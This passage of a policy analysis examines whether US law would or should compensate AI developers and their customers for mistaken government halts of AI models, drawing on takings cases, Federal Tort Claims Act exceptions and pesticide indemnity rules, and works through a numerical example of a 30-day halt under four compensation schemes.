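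Rose Acre did win on expectations, because the rules responded to a new discovery that hens could pass salmonella into their eggs. AI developers would find it harder to claim they were surprised when they have published warnings about their own models.

A developer's best precedent is *Yancey v. United States* (1990), in which the government had to compensate the owners of a healthy flock of breeder turkeys that lost 77% of its value during a bird flu quarantine. The developer would argue that its model, like the turkeys, was not dangerous. The government would distinguish *Yancey*, as the Federal Circuit did in *Rose Acre*, because the flu posed little risk to people.

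Rose Acre filed its claim in 1992 and lost in 2009, so even a developer with a good claim might wait many years for compensation.

### Negligence claims

Contino and Kuersten (2023) explain in *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* that for much of US history, nobody could sue the federal government for a wrongful injury without its consent. The act now allows such suits, with exceptions. One exception covers decisions that involve an official's discretion, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused" (PolicyRisk, *Title 28, §2680*). Deciding whether a danger justifies the cost of a halt involves this kind of discretion, so a careless judgment would usually be protected. The same provision protects employees who use due care in carrying out a statute, even if a court later finds the statute invalid.

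The discretionary function exception does not cover an official who breaks a specific rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby had caught polio from a vaccine, and his family alleged that officials had licensed it without test data that the rules required. The Supreme Court let the claim proceed. If a halt statute required officials to repeat a test before signing an order, a developer might be able to sue if they skipped it. The developer would still have to show that a private person who did something similar would be liable under state law.

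A mistake in carrying out an order might also fall outside the exception. In 2025 the Supreme Court revived a family's lawsuit over an FBI raid on the wrong house but left the lower court to decide whether the exception applied, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025). Halting the wrong company's model through a clerical error would resemble that raid, but halting a model after misreading its evaluation would not.

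The act also bars claims for damage caused by a federal quarantine. Government lawyers might argue that isolating a self-copying AI agent counts as a quarantine. A judge would probably limit the word to disease control, but the government would seldom need the argument because the discretion exception already covers most halts.

Customers have even less chance of recovering compensation. PolicyRisk lists interference with contract among the excluded claims, and takings law is unlikely to help them either. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steelmaker's output, and the Supreme Court denied compensation to a buyer who had a valuable contract for some of it. Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June order, would have faced the same obstacle if it had asked for damages.

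### How Congress paid for suspended pesticides

Congress can promise compensation that the Constitution does not require, as it did for pesticides in 1972 in section 15 of the pesticide law. Until 1988, according to EPA's *FIFRA Amendments of 1988*, the agency had to reimburse holders of a suspended and cancelled pesticide for their losses, up to what the product had cost. It also had to accept some of the stock and dispose of it at government expense. The government's costs therefore grew with the amount of hazardous product in warehouses.

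In 1988 Congress cut the scheme back, largely to save money. In *1988 FIFRA Amendments*, Ferguson and Gray (1989) present the limits on these payments and new fees on industry as ways to fund EPA's review of older pesticides. Under the U.S. Code (2014), manufacturers can now receive a payment only if Congress has approved a specific sum in advance. Farmers and other end users kept a more secure right, because their payments come from a standing federal appropriation for legal judgments. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 7, §136m*, they receive what they paid for the product, up to its market value. Dealers generally have to seek reimbursement from whoever sold them the pesticide.

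Drafters of an AI halt law should not copy the compensation trigger in U.S. pesticide law. Under *7 USC 136m*, EPA pays a company only if it suspends a pesticide and then cancels it. A company gets nothing if EPA lifts the suspension, which is reasonable when it can sell its stock again. But an AI developer cannot recover the time it loses to a mistaken halt, and the same trigger would compensate only developers whose models were found to be dangerous.

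Section 15 also contains an exception worth borrowing. According to the text on FindLaw, EPA does not have to pay someone who knew facts that disqualified the pesticide and kept producing it without promptly telling the agency.

### Whether the government should pay

The main argument for compensation is fairness. The public benefits when officials act before they are certain, so the halted company should not bear the whole cost when they are wrong. Compensation could also make officials more careful, because the losses they impose otherwise never appear in any government budget.

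Having to compensate companies for mistaken halts might make officials hesitate when hours matter. How strongly it affects them depends on who pays. If the money came from the agency's own budget, one large award could leave it unable to hire evaluators. If it came from the government's standing fund for legal judgments, the agency would lose no money and its officials might not care. Congress could use that fund and require the agency to explain each award publicly. This would embarrass officials who made bad decisions but leave the agency's budget intact.

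Compensation can also reward carelessness. A developer with weak safeguards is more likely to face a halt, and full payment would remove much of its reason to improve them. Congress could refuse payment to a developer that hid an incident, destroyed logs or ignored its own safety rules. This rule would give developers a financial reason to report problems early.

The statute must also define a mistake, since a halt can be a sound decision even if the danger never materialises. Compensating developers for every false alarm would be generous but expensive. Under a narrower rule, they would be compensated only if an independent reviewer found that the evidence available at the time did not support the order, or that officials kept it in force after the evidence no longer supported it.

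### A 30-day halt under four rules

Suppose officials take a hosted model offline for 30 days, and a reviewer later finds that the evidence never supported the order. Assume the following:

- The developer loses $20 million a day in sales and saves $5 million a day in running costs, for a net loss of $450 million.
- Customers lose $150 million from delayed work and switching to other models.
- An industry fund would pay half of each loss and collect the money equally from five developers, including the halted one.

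The assumed sales loss is within the range estimated earlier for the June outage.

| Rule | Developer receives | Customers receive | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compensation | $450 million | $150 million | Taxpayers, $600 million |
| Only developers without fault | $450 million, or nothing if at fault | Nothing | Taxpayers, $450 million or nothing |
| Industry fund | $225 million | $75 million | Five developers, $60 million each |
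| No compensation | Nothing | Nothing | Developer and customers bear the $600 million loss |

Paying no compensation costs the government the least and is close to current law. It also makes officials least hesitant to order a halt, but a small developer could go bankrupt because of someone else's mistake.

The industry fund would recover some of the windfall that rivals receive when they gain customers during a halt. If half of the halted developer's lost sales went to the other four companies, they would take in $300 million in revenue, not all of it profit, and pay $240 million into the fund. The halted developer would keep $165 million after paying its own share. But five companies are too few to spread the risk well, and careful ones would pay for officials' mistakes.

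The fault rule is the best starting point, but it should also cover customers. They don't control the model's safeguards, so a developer's misconduct is no reason to deny them payment. Paying half of their direct costs would still leave them a reason to arrange backups.

Congress could also make developers bear their own losses for the first seven days of any halt. Officials could then act in an emergency without worrying about compensating developers for the first week, but would have to consider the cost of continuing once they had time to check the evidence. In the example, a developer without fault would receive $345 million for the remaining 23 days, and customers would receive $75 million. Customers should be compensated from the first day, because their losses are often greatest before they can find a substitute.

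For a training halt, the statute could cover the rent on idle chips, which an auditor can verify from invoices. It should probably exclude the value of a lost lead over competitors, since nobody can reliably estimate what a model would have earned if it had been released a month earlier.
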